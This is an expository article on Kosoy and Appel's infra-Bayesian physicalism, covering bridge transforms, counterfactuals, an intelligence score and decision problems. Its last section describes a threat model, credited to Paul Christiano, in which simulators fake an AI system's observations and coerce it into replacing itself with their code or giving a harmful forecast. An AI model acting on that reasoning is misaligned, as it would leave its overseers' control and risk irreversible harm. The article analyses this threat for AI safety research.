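If $s$ changes nothing, the two lines add up to 0.7 red and 0.3 green, as the hypothesis requires. If $s$ replaces 0 with 1, the second line disappears, because 1 isn't in {0}. The first line becomes a contribution that gives output 1 a weight of 0.2 on red and 0.3 on green. Neither weight exceeds the hypothesis's 0.2 for red and 0.8 for green, and an ultradistribution contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, so the split passes. With any more red in the first line, the split would fail, because the swap would give output 1 more red than the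 hypothesis allows. The unrealized share therefore can't exceed 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

By the same formula, if the light were always red for 0 and always green for 1, the distance would be 1, and the program would certainly be realized. If both rows were identical, the distance would be 0, and the program could be unrealized with any probability up to 1. The unreliable computer's two probabilities for the lamp being on, 0.9 and 0.2, differ by 0.7, so if $P$ is the only program under consideration, it is unrealized with probability at most 0.3.

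### Why no computation is ever ruled out

The formula gives an upper bound. Another box always runs the program but has a faulty display, which shows the wrong colour with probability 0.3 when the output is 0 and 0.2 when it is 1. Its colours have the same probabilities as in the first table. An agent that knows only those probabilities can conclude that the box runs the program at least half the time, but it can't rule out that the box always does.

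The bridge transform has this one-sidedness built in. If it allows a triple $(y, \alpha, x)$, it also allows the triple with $\alpha$ replaced by any subset of $\alpha$ that still contains $y$, because a smaller set leaves fewer swaps to test. Kosoy and Appel call this downward closure. The smallest such set contains only $y$, which means that every program is realized. This set always passes, because any swap to a different universe falls outside it and is ignored. The agent can therefore be certain that a computation is running, but never that one isn't. This leads to the monotonicity principle, which restricts what a physicalist agent can value.

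Kosoy defended the one-sidedness to Filan by pointing out that any description of the world may be a coarse version of a finer one. Physicists describe the world with quantum fields, but smaller structures may lie underneath and run programs that this description leaves out. An agent that claimed to know a program isn't running would be claiming that no finer description exists.

A related property, refinement, makes this precise. Adding detail to a description can lower the upper bound on the probability that a program is unrealized, but can't raise it. Suppose the box with the faulty display stores the program's output in a memory chip. A description that mentions only the light gives a bound of 0.5. A description that includes the chip gives two distributions with no overlap, so the bound falls to 0. The bound can't rise because any set $\alpha$ that passes the test with the chip in the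 description also passes without it, since leaving the chip out of the description can't turn an allowed combination into a forbidden one. Adding the light's brightness instead leaves the bound at 0.5 if the brightness depends only on the colour.

Refinement also holds when the agent keeps the same physical states but learns more about them. A more informative hypothesis is a smaller set of contributions, so fewer swaps stay within it and its bridge transform is smaller. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge a direct conflict between refinement and being able to say that a computation is not running. They kept refinement, which seems the right priority for an agent whose first description of the world is bound to be crude.

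### Mixing and repeating

Two hypotheses can each imply that the world runs a program even though their average does not. In Kosoy and Appel's example, a program prints 0 or 1, and a physical state is also 0 or 1. The state always equals the output under the first hypothesis and is always the opposite under the second. Either way, the output can be determined from the state, so both hypotheses imply that the world runs the program. When the two are averaged with equal weight, the state is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, whatever the program prints, so the world may not run the program.

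The same thing happens when someone encrypts a message bit by tossing a coin and flipping the bit on heads. The encrypted bit alone reveals nothing, but the encrypted bit and a record of the coin toss together reveal the message. If the physical description includes something that shows which hypothesis is true, mixing loses nothing. Kosoy and Appel's agent gets this benefit automatically. Because each hypothesis may have its own set $\Phi$, the agent applies the bridge transform to each one separately, drops the physical states, and only then averages the results:

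$$\mathrm{Br}(\zeta \ltimes \Theta) := \sum_i \zeta(i)\; \mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\, \mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

Here $\zeta(i)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $\Theta_i$. The result covers only computational universes and sets $\alpha$, which mean the same thing under every hypothesis.

Applying the bridge transform a second time adds nothing. Suppose each box had no light, only a label showing its set $\alpha$, and the agent treated the label as the physical state. The label {0} is compatible only with output 0, so the program is realized, while {0, 1} is compatible with both outputs, so the program may be unrealized. The second transform returns the same labels, apart from the smaller sets that downward closure always allows. If it added information, the first transform would have missed some of what the physical state shows about computations.

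Whether one program runs can reveal the output of another. Suppose $B$ has only two possible outputs, and a computer runs $A$ exactly when $B$ prints 0. Then anyone who can tell whether $A$ is running can work out what $B$ printed. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that in this case $B$ has to be realized too.

### Why a single distribution is not enough

The construction depends on Knightian uncertainty about what programs print. If an agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, its hypothesis excludes every computational universe with a different answer, so no such universe can be in $\alpha$, whatever the physical state is. The program that computes 2 + 2 is then realized in every world the agent can describe, as Kosoy says, and this includes an empty world.

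Ordinary uncertainty doesn't help much. Even if a Bayesian agent gives each output of a program probability 1/2 and thinks that nothing physical depends on it, the program does not come out as possibly unrealized. Suppose we give weight 0.1 to the claim that the output is 0 and the physical state is consistent with either output. That leaves 0.4 on a realized 0 and 0.5 on a realized 1. A swap that turns 0 into 1 and leaves 1 alone discards the 0.4 but moves the 0.1 to output 1, raising its weight to 0.6. The agent's only distribution gives output 1 a weight of 0.5, so the test fails. The same argument rules out any positive weight in place of 0.1.

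The program is therefore certain to be realized in every full distribution that passes. Contributions with a total below 1 can still leave it unrealized, which is presumably why Kosoy says only that, for Bayesian hypotheses, "more or less" all programs are always running. The problem disappears with Knightian uncertainty, because the hypothesis then contains a distribution that gives output 1 all the weight, so the result of the swap is still in the hypothesis.

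### Whether realization is objective

If certainty makes a program realized, two agents with different knowledge may disagree about what the same world runs. When a computer runs $P$ and displays the output, an agent that has proved $Q$ always prints the opposite of $P$ counts both programs as realized, while an agent without the proof counts only $P$.

Kosoy and Appel raise a general form of this objection themselves. If a hypothesis includes some fact about computations, its bridge transform treats that fact as physically settled everywhere. A hypothesis is only what some agent believes, so realization would be subjective, even though the theory is meant to stop giving the observer a special place.

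Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent's knowledge is also part of the physical world. Once an agent has learned that $Q$ prints the opposite of $P$, its memory contains that fact, so the state of the world does depend on it. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist has to agree that if the first learns the fact, the fact is physically settled. They conclude only that there is "possibly" a sense in which realization is objective, and they would like a formal theory of the question, partly for a practical reason. If a person and an AI system disagreed about which computations are realized, they could start from the same loss function and still pursue different things.

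Kosoy suggested to Filan that such a theory might prove a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem for physicalist agents that live in the same universe. Under Aumann's theorem, rational agents with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each one's hypotheses describe the world from its own point of view. Kosoy's conjecture, which had no proof in 2022, relies on physicalist agents describing the world from nobody's point of view.

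The reply works well for facts that somebody in the world has learned, but it doesn't cover hypotheses about worlds that contain no such agent. An agent that has proved a theorem and then considers a lifeless universe will still treat the theorem as settled there, although nothing in that universe records it. This may not matter much in practice, since an agent can mostly ignore worlds in which it doesn't exist. But it means the transform describes a world together with what the agent already knows.

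The definition also depends only on a program's outputs, not on the steps that lead to them. Suppose a program simulates a person for a year and then prints 0 whatever happened. Anyone who reads the last line of the code knows the output, so the program is realized, even if nobody has ever run the simulation. An agent that cares about the simulated person therefore has to include other programs, such as one for each day that prints the person's state on that day, because nobody can get those outputs from the last line.

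### Infinite sets and a second transform

The 2021 definitions assume finitely many programs, outputs, physical states and time steps. Some properties depend on this, including the continuity of the bridge transform, which means that a small change in the hypothesis's probabilities makes only a small change in the result. Continuity can fail when there are infinitely many physical states. Suppose the physical state is the position of a pointer, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The pointer stands at 0.5 if a program prints 0 and slightly to the right if it prints 1. The program is certainly realized as long as the two positions differ, however slightly, but it may be unrealized once they coincide. Kosoy and Appel report that a more general form of continuity, called Scott continuity, still appears to hold.

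Allowing infinitely many programs causes a different difficulty. Kosoy first thought that the transform would need only a topology, which describes which computational universes are close to one another. That ran into problems, so she proposed a new mathematical structure for $\Gamma$, which she calls a profinite field space. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that the theory should extend smoothly to infinite sets. It also notes that an infra-Bayesian agent can ignore all but finitely many programs, so the restriction to finite sets may be less serious than it looks.

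A later paper, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, models an agent as a policy and a memory tape that interact with a quantum environment. The hypothesis applies the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of measurement results, to each measurable quantity separately and leaves the correlations between them unspecified. The bridge transform then determines which copies of the agent, with which observations on their tapes, the universe realizes.

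*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also proposes a second bridge transform. It calls the original one liberal and the new one conservative. The conservative transform starts from the members of the original transform whose sets $\alpha$ are as large as possible, and adds only what is needed to form a consistent belief. It can therefore imply that a program is not running. For the box with the red and green light, every full distribution it allows leaves the program unrealized with probability exactly 0.5, whereas the original transform allows any probability from 0 to 0.5.

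The conservative transform no longer has the refinement property. Suppose there is a single physical state and a program that prints 1 or 2, and the agent knows nothing about either. The original transform allows every possibility, but with the conservative transform the agent concludes that the physical world has no connection with the program. If the agent then learns that the program prints 1, it concludes that the program is realized, which it had ruled out. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the largest sets but rejected the idea for this reason, and they expected it to interfere with learning.

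In the new proposal, this drawback is the tradeoff for removing the restriction on values. Applying the conservative transform a second time still adds nothing, and the transform can produce every belief about realized computations that passes the swapping test. Nobody has yet found a list of properties that only one transform satisfies, and the 2025 proposal lists this as an open problem. Until someone does, the choice between the two transforms depends on whether an agent has more need for refinement or for the ability to say that a computation isn't happening.

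## How a physicalist agent evaluates its policies

A physicalist hypothesis doesn't take actions as inputs, so the agent can't evaluate an action by feeding it to the hypothesis, as AIXI does. The agent is a program $G$, and running it on a history $h$, written $G(h)$, outputs an action. To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that $G$ outputs what the policy prescribes, then works out the worst expected loss that its beliefs allow under that supposition. The hard part is deciding which runs of $G$ the supposition should cover.

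### Supposing that the program acts differently

When an agent choosing between a 5-dollar note and a 10-dollar note supposes that $G$ takes the 5, it keeps only the contributions in its belief that give no weight to computational universes where $G$ takes the 10. It doesn't rescale the remaining contributions, so it never divides zero by zero.

This goes wrong if the agent has ordinary probabilities for its own behaviour. For example, say the loss is 1 for taking the 10 and 6 for taking the 5, and the agent is 99 per cent sure that it will take the 10. Supposing that it takes the 10 leaves a total probability of 0.99 and an expected loss of 0.99. Supposing that it takes the 5 leaves a total probability of 0.01 and an expected loss of 0.06, because missing probability counts as a loss of zero. The agent therefore takes the 5, because the low probability it gave to that action made the expected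 loss small.

Complete Knightian uncertainty about $G$'s output prevents this. The belief then contains a full distribution for each choice, so the two losses are 1 and 6, and the agent takes the 10. The toy agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has this kind of uncertainty about its entire policy.

### Real memories and false ones

Write $G_y(h)$ for the action that $G$ prints on history $h$ in computational universe $y$, and recall that $\alpha$ is the set of universes that the physical state can't tell apart. The simplest way to suppose that $G$ follows a policy $\pi$ is to require it on every history whatever. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive counterfactual:

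$$C^{\pi}_{\text{naive}} := \{(y,\alpha) : G_y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every history } h\}$$

The way a physicalist agent evaluates its policies matches updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. The usual test case is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin, and on tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. After seeing tails, an agent that updates on the coin keeps its money, while an updateless agent pays because the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss.

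Kosoy and Appel are broadly sympathetic to this way of choosing. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents updateless decision theory as a natural result of infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy said on AXRP (2021) that the theory handles both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. A physicalist agent also chooses a whole policy in advance. But Kosoy and Appel reject the naive counterfactual because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that someone starts with false memories.

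Suppose a thirsty agent can test a well with a strip that turns blue if the water is safe. It gives weight 0.9 to a hypothesis in which the well and the test are real. Under this hypothesis, it tests the water, sees blue, and then has a loss of 0 if it drinks and 1 if it refuses. It gives the other 0.1 to a hypothesis in which there is no well or test, and a simulator starts $G$ with the false record "tested, saw blue". The simulator causes a loss of 20 if $G$ answers "drink" and 0 if it refuses. Under the naive counterfactual, drinking after seeing blue has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.9, so the agent refuses. More tests wouldn't help, because a simulator can fabricate a record of a hundred tests as easily as a record of one.

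Definition 1.5 in Kosoy and Appel's work replaces this with a "fair" counterfactual. It covers only a set $H_{y\alpha}$ of real histories. A history $h$ belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

- At every earlier point in $h$, all the universes in $\alpha$ agree that $G$ takes the action that $h$ records. In other words, the world has run $G$ on each earlier part of the history, and $G$ did choose those actions.
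- Some complete lifetime that begins with $h$ is consistent with $y$. This condition concerns a computer on which the agent can run other programs. If $h$ records that the computer printed 64 for 7 × 9, and the program prints 63 in $y$, the computer is faulty and $h$ doesn't count.

The counterfactual then constrains $G$ on these histories alone:

$$C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}} := \{(y,\alpha) : G_y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every } h \in H_{y\alpha}\}$$

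In the simulator's world, nobody ran $G$ on the empty history, so the record of the test fails the first condition. Assuming that $G$ follows a particular policy therefore no longer constrains the answer it gives the simulator, and the worst-case loss is 20 under either policy. The simulator's hypothesis adds 2 to the loss of both policies, so it doesn't affect the choice. Drinking has a total loss of 2 and refusing has a total loss of 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, so the agent drinks.

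Kosoy told Filan that she means logical continuity, not physical continuity. An agent that sleeps or undergoes general anaesthesia keeps its continuity because it resumes its sequence of actions and observations where it left off. Continuity breaks if the record contains an action that $G$ would never take. If the agent really did test the well, and a simulator elsewhere replays the same record, both run the same computation $G(h)$, and the agent is responsible for the consequences of its output in both places.

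Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. Their one result in its favour is that the fair set depends only on what a policy does on histories it could have produced. The real test would be a guarantee about learning. Kosoy sketched one to Filan, in which an agent that can discover which universe it is in through an experiment that does it no harm should do as well as if it had known from the start. The 2021 work proves no such bound. Kosoy has since argued that agents can't in general learn about the physical world, because of traps, and now aims instead for agents to learn about mathematics through computational experiments. That version has to ignore the side effects of running the experiments, which is a significant limitation for a theory of embedded agents.

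### From hypotheses to a loss

The loss function $L$ assigns a number to each pair $(y, \alpha)$, so it depends on what programs print and on which of them the world runs. Suppose an agent wants the world to run a program that simulates a garden, with a loss of 0 if the program is realized and 1 if it isn't. The agent can press one of two buttons on a machine, and it has two hypotheses about the result. One describes the machine by its gears and the other by its circuits:

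| Hypothesis | Prior weight | If $G$ presses left | If $G$ presses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gears | 3/4 | the garden runs with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 | the garden doesn't run |
| Circuits | 1/4 | the garden doesn't run | the garden runs |

The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, drops the physical states and mixes the results with weights 3/4 and 1/4. It then keeps only the contributions that are consistent with the policy, and takes the highest expected loss among them. In symbols, with $\zeta$ for the prior and $\top_C$ for complete uncertainty over which member of a set $C$ is the case, the loss of a policy is

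$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi, \zeta) := \big(\mathrm{Br}(\zeta \ltimes \Theta) \cap \top_{C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}}}\big)(L).$$

Pressing left has a loss of 3/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.625, and pressing right has a loss of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so the agent presses left. (The bridge transform can't establish that the garden isn't running, but this makes no difference here, because the worst case is that it isn't.)

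How hard it is to compute the best policy depends on the prior, as it does for a Cartesian agent. Kosoy told Filan that an analogue of Solomonoff's prior would make the best policy uncomputable, and that a bounded version would make it computable but would take a great deal of computation. She also had preliminary results suggesting that, for some simple infra-Bayesian problems, good policies are about as hard to find as in the classical case.

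### A score in bits

So far the code $G$ has stayed fixed while the policy varied. But the code determines the policy, so Kosoy and Appel also want to compare programs. They score a program by how rarely a random policy would do as well, whereas Legg's measure scores a policy by its expected reward.

Let $G^*$ be the policy that $G$ actually follows, and let $\beta$ be a baseline mixture, a probability distribution from which to draw rival policies. The *physicalist intelligence* of $G$ is

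$$g(G \mid \beta; \zeta, L) := -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \beta}\big[L_{\text{pol}}(G, \pi, \zeta) \le L_{\text{pol}}(G, G^*, \zeta)\big].$$

An agent that can meet ten histories, with two actions available on each, has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible policies. Suppose $\beta$ draws each with equal probability. If no other policy does as well as $G$'s, the share of policies that do at least as well is 1 in 1,024, and $g$ is 10 bits. If 256 policies do at least as well, including $G$'s own, $g$ is 2 bits. If every policy does at least as well, $g$ is 0.

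$g$ depends only on how programs rank by loss. Doubling every loss leaves $g$ unchanged, and a program that beats its rivals narrowly gets the same score as one that beats them by a wide margin. This removes the need for the cap on total reward that Legg and Hutter used, but it also means $g$ doesn't measure whether a few more bits are worth having.

Almost all policies are noise over a long life, so equal probabilities are a poor baseline, and Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for $\beta$ instead. This prior limits the score, because $G$'s own policy always counts among those that do at least as well. If a 50-bit program could produce that policy, $g$ can't be much above 50 bits. An agent therefore needs a complicated policy to be very intelligent by this measure, but having one isn't enough.

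The code $G$ appears in $L_{\text{pol}}$ as well as in the policy because the fair counterfactual refers to runs of $G$, and so does the loss function of a selfish agent, which cares about its own experiences. Two programs that always act alike can therefore get different scores if the worlds in the prior run one but not the other. Whoever calculates the score has to know the code, but the agent doesn't, so in principle the measure also applies to people.

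### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg's measure. The physicalist counterpart would be an agent with infinite $g$, which a random policy would have no chance of matching. Kosoy and Appel explain that no such agent exists. One reason is that $g$ is undefined for an uncomputable agent like AIXI, because the hypotheses must include the runs of $G$ among their programs.

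One could stretch the definition to cover agents that no single program describes, but then a circle appears. Suppose someone works out the best policy for an agent with a certain code, and rewrites the code to follow that policy. The fair counterfactual and the loss function now refer to the new code, and a different policy may be best for it. An ideal agent would have to be optimal by the standard that its own code sets:

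$$L_{\text{pol}}(G, G^*, \zeta) = \min_{\pi} L_{\text{pol}}(G, \pi, \zeta)$$

Kosoy and Appel see no obvious reason why this equation should have a solution.

They do expect programs to come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss. A program can obtain its own code by quining, a standard trick. It can then search by brute force for a policy whose loss, evaluated using that code, is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, and follow it. The search is part of the code from the beginning, so finding the policy doesn't change the code and the circularity doesn't arise. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, fewer random policies do as well, so $g$ should rise without limit.

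This is expected but has not been proved. It requires a version of the theory with infinite lifetimes, because the agent with 1,024 equally likely policies can never score above 10 bits and the 2021 definitions cover only finite horizons. Kosoy has also pointed out that more than one program can satisfy a self-referential definition like this, so the theory may prescribe different behaviour for different programs.

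### When there really is a boundary

If an agent stands outside its environment, the physicalist calculation should agree with the Cartesian one. Kosoy and Appel check this by translating Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones. They start with a *causal law* $W$, which gives an ultradistribution over lifetimes (complete records of actions and observations) for each policy and amounts to a set of ordinary environments. The only computations in the translation are the runs of $G$, so a computational universe is a policy. The physical state is the agent's lifetime. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy, and $W$ connects the policy to the lifetime.

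For example, suppose an agent acts, sees a red or green light, and acts again, with two actions available each time. It has five decisions to prepare for: its first action and its reply to each of the four combinations of first action and light. This makes 32 policies. If the agent lives through "left, red, left", eight policies are consistent with that lifetime. They agree on the first action and on the reply to red after left, but can differ on the other three decisions. These eight form the largest possible $\alpha$, so the physical state determines two runs of $G$, the same two that the agent lived through.

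Corollary 4.3 uses this to show that the two calculations agree. If $L_{\text{phys}}$ is the physicalist version of a Cartesian loss function $L$, then

$$\big(\mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_W) \cap \top_{C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}}}\big)(L_{\text{phys}}) = W(\pi; L).$$

The left side is the physicalist loss of policy $\pi$ under the translated hypothesis $\Theta_W$, and the right side is the loss a Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent would calculate. Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent with a computer that can run other programs. Both results assume that what the agent sees on its computer is consistent with what the programs really print.

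Corollary 4.5 also assumes no entanglement, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the other programs don't depend on its own policy. This holds for a program that calculates digits of pi but not for one that simulates the agent. Kosoy and Appel consider this assumption substantive because a physicalist agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation, whereas a Cartesian agent has no such expectation.

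The agreement covers losses but not priors. The translated hypothesis is complicated because it has to include the agent's source code, and a high $g$ requires complicated code. An intelligent physicalist therefore initially gives very little weight to the idea that it stands outside the world.

### Newcomb's problem and simulated copies

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing, and the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by running $G$ on the history the agent is about to face. The predictor and the agent are then running the same computation, which has one output. The agent therefore gets $10 if $G$ takes only the opaque box and $1 if $G$ takes both, so it takes only the opaque box. Kosoy's earlier treatment had to assign infinite reward to false predictions, but here false predictions aren't among the possibilities.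 The two copies in separate rooms also run $G$ on the same history, so a physicalist agent presses B.

Problems arise when a predictor runs $G$ on a history that may never happen. For example, if both boxes are transparent, the predictor simulates the agent looking at a full $10 box, and fills the real one only if the simulated agent leaves the $1 alone. This doesn't fit a causal law, because what the agent sees depends on what it would do in a different situation. Kosoy and Appel say that the physicalist and Cartesian calculations can disagree in this case, since a selfish agent may count the simulation as its own experience.

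Whether they do disagree turns on how long the simulation lasts. Suppose it continues until the simulated agent has counted its money. Under the selfish loss function that Kosoy and Appel propose, the best-off copy determines the loss:

| On seeing a full box, $G$ takes | Simulated copy | Real copy | Best-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the $10 box only | sees a full box, gets $10 | sees a full box, gets $10 | $10 |
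| both boxes | sees a full box, gets $11 | sees an empty box, gets $1 | $11 |

A Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent considers only its real copy, so it takes one box and gets $10. The selfish physicalist takes both boxes because some copy of it receives $11. That money is simulated, but the agent's loss function does not distinguish simulated money from real money.

Kosoy and Appel propose, as one remedy, considering predictors that stop their simulations early. If the simulation ends when the copy has made its choice, the copy never receives anything, and the selfish loss function counts the rest of its life as the worst case, so the simulated copy is no longer the best-off one. Taking both boxes is then worth $1, the real copy's payoff, and taking one is worth $10, so the physicalist agrees with the Cartesian agent again. The same applies to a predictor that proves what $G$ would do without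 running it. Such a predictor still realizes the choice, because the contents of the box depend on it, but it realizes nothing that comes afterwards.

The other remedy is a loss function that isn't selfish and counts only the copies in "baseline reality". It would ignore the simulated column of the table, however long the simulation ran. Kosoy and Appel don't spell out such a function, and it looks hard to write. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent recognises no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. The function would therefore have to identify baseline reality by the computations it contains, and a predictor with enough computing power could run those too. The first remedy is more convincing, but it doesn't help an agent whose predictor runs the simulation to the end.

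The fair counterfactual creates a separate disagreement with updateless decision theory, even when the simulations stop early. In an example of Kosoy's, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. An updateless agent commits to one box in both cases and gets $10. A physicalist agent that presses A regards a history in which it pressed B as a false memory, so its policy does not constrain what $G$ does there. In the worst case, $G$ would take both boxes after B, which leaves the opaque box empty whatever the agent does after A. The agent may therefore take both boxes and get $1. It loses $9 here because of the same rule that let it trust its test of the well. Kosoy has said that she is willing to give up some of the updateless theory's recommendations to get agents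 that can learn.

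## Finding oneself in the world without bridge rules

Each of AIXI's hypotheses needs a bridge rule that specifies where the agent's percepts and actions are in the physical world. Physicalist hypotheses have no such rule, because the agent locates itself by looking for runs of its program $G$.

In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. Given a red room as input, $G$ outputs which arm to lift. The agent supposes first that this output is "left", then that it is "right". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world runs $G$ on the red room, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. If the world doesn't depend on $G$'s output for any input, the agent doesn't exist there and can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

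### The price of a bridge rule

A physical theory describes things like quantum fields, and translating those into the pixels of one camera takes a long, arbitrary set of instructions, called a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel think this rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. This undermines the reason for using a simplicity prior, which is that the world follows simple laws. An AIXI-like agent also starts out thinking that it is about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, since the two bridge rules take about as many bits. A physicalist agent knows from the start that it is whatever runs $G$.

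Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra bits in a bridge rule can slow practical learners far more than they slow Solomonoff's predictor, which they acknowledge would need only about 8,000 mistakes to learn an 8,000-bit rule. In their example, an agent has to enter an $n$-digit password. It gets a reward if the password is right and can try again if it is wrong. The learning time grows as $2^n$, so a 20-digit binary password may take 1,048,576 attempts, because each wrong attempt rules out only one password. If a screen showed the same 20 digits one at a time, a predictor could learn them with at most 20 mistakes, because each mistake reveals a digit.

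The password game is an extreme case. Kosoy and Appel also cite a bound by Russo and Van Roy for Thompson sampling, in which the time needed to reach a given level of regret grows with the square of the prior's entropy. By that bound, doubling the number of unknown bits quadruples the time. Longer hypotheses also take more computation because there are more of them to test.

These examples show that extra bits can be hard to learn, but they don't show that the bits in a bridge rule are. If an agent guesses wrong about which camera is its own, the next frame usually differs from its prediction in thousands of pixels. Finding out which signals move an arm is a little more like guessing a password, but a robot normally sees something move long before it has every signal right.

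It is also unclear how many bits a physicalist hypothesis saves. It still has to specify how physical states depend on programs, and a list of the places where the world runs $G$ would itself be a bridge rule. A shorter hypothesis might specify that the world's next state is the output of a certain program for the laws of physics. How that program's output depends on $G$'s would then be a mathematical question, and the hypothesis wouldn't need to specify the answer.

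Comparing the description lengths requires a definite simplicity prior, which Kosoy and Appel left open in 2021. Kosoy has since sketched a candidate in which each hypothesis is a program that compares two computational universes. The program can look up any computation's output in both universes, but it may report that the physical world distinguishes the universes only if it has found an output on which they differ. It also has one supply of random bits and another of bits about which the agent has Knightian uncertainty. The sketch makes the idea of a short physicalist hypothesis more precise, but it doesn't include an estimate of the hypothesis's length for any real physical theory.

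### A towel over the camera

Suppose someone is about to throw a towel over a robot's camera, which will turn every pixel black. The robot might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all its pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then doubles. A physicist would dismiss this at once. But AIXI's bridge rule already includes a description of the pixels, so the exception adds only a few bits to the hypothesis's length.

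Suppose the hypothesis adds 10 bits to ordinary physics for "all pixels black" and 10 for "the constant doubles", so it has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. A long record of normal images can't reduce this share, because both hypotheses predict the same images until the towel lands. Many other hypotheses with different consequences add to the robot's doubt. If the robot still works after the towel lands, it can rule out the hypotheses that predicted something other than what it observed, but not the ones about the first time every pixel is white.

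*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the problem of privilege, because a Cartesian agent treats its own observations as more fundamental than the laws of physics. A physicalist hypothesis about ordinary physics contains no description of the camera. Adding one in terms of particles or fields, so that the constant could depend on the towel, might take thousands of bits. The hypothesis could instead refer to the world running $G$ on a history of black images, but Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would add about as many bits as there are in $G$'s source code.

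This seems the most convincing of their arguments, since it doesn't depend on how quickly an agent learns. Its practical importance is harder to judge, because Kosoy and Appel say that AIXI-like agents would have high uncertainty after such events but give no figures, and a doubt of one in a million matters only if a great deal is at stake.

### Theories that explain the agent

The theory of evolution explains why people exist, and people count that in its favour. They can then use the theory to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy told Filan that a Cartesian agent can't reason this way, because it defines everything in terms of its own experience. That is slightly too strong, since AIXI's hypotheses include programs that simulate the world from long before the agent's first percept, and fossils could be evidence for them. But AIXI can't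 treat its own existence as evidence, because all its hypotheses presuppose an agent.

A physicalist hypothesis may describe a world with no copies of the agent, one copy or many. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two theories, and the world runs the agent's program with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If the agent exists, a medicine reduces its loss by 2 under the first theory and increases it by 10 under the second. An agent that assumes it exists under either theory expects the medicine to increase its loss by (10 − 2)/2 = 4, so it refuses. Leaving Knightian uncertainty aside, a physicalist agent expects a benefit of 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9 and a harm of 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, so it takes the medicine. The first theory affects the decision more because the agent's choice is more likely to matter under that theory.

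Some philosophers would go further and give a world with ten copies of the agent ten times the weight of a world with one. A physicalist agent doesn't, because it considers only whether a world runs $G$ on a given history, not how many times. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking what counts as a copy. Two servers in separate rooms that run the same program look like two copies. The answer is less clear if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. Thicker wires in one computer presumably don't make more copies. The agent does distinguish copies in the same world that have different experiences, such as one in a red room and one in a green room.

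Hypotheses with very many copies of the agent could cause trouble, since a world that runs the agent's program $G$ on every possible stream of observations is compatible with anything the agent sees. Kosoy and Appel expect these hypotheses to have little influence, because the agent's policy hardly changes the loss under them. For example, a selfish agent choosing a lottery ticket has a loss that depends on its best-off copy. In a world that runs $G$ on every stream, some copy sees itself win whichever ticket $G$ chooses, so the agent's choice depends on other hypotheses, in which the ticket matters.

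This protection depends on what the agent values. If an agent cared only about raising its left arm, its policy would matter as much in the vast world as anywhere else, and the hypothesis would keep its influence. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge such exceptions but consider them contrived.

### Simulators with a simpler story

Bridge rules also expose an agent to manipulation by beings that may not exist. Kosoy credits this argument to Paul Christiano and told Filan that it sounds absurd at first but becomes more convincing on reflection.

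Suppose a universe with fairly simple laws contains intelligent beings who want to influence ours. They know that people here are building a powerful AI system, so they simulate that system and everything it observes. They write its observations into something easy to describe in their physics, such as the spins of a row of particles. If the AI system is Cartesian, it can now explain its observations either by being on Earth, which requires a long bridge rule to a particular camera, or by being in the simulation, which requires only a short rule for reading the spins. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, it starts with $2^{100}$ times the weight of the first. Both have predicted every observation correctly, so the system is practically certain that it is in a simulation.

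The simulators can then, for example, make something wonderful happen in the simulation if the system replaces itself with code of their choosing, and something terrible if it doesn't. The real system expects the same consequences, so it replaces itself. Nothing wonderful happens on Earth, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the original system no longer exists to learn from this. Filan pointed out that a threat might never be tested, because a system that always obeys never finds out what would have happened if it had disobeyed. Kosoy added that a system that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, since the simulators could make it output a forecast that causes irreversible harm.

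The attack works only if the AI system can predict in some detail what the simulators want, because otherwise it can't know what they would reward. Kosoy and Appel think this is possible for a system that understands well enough what kinds of universes and inhabitants could exist.

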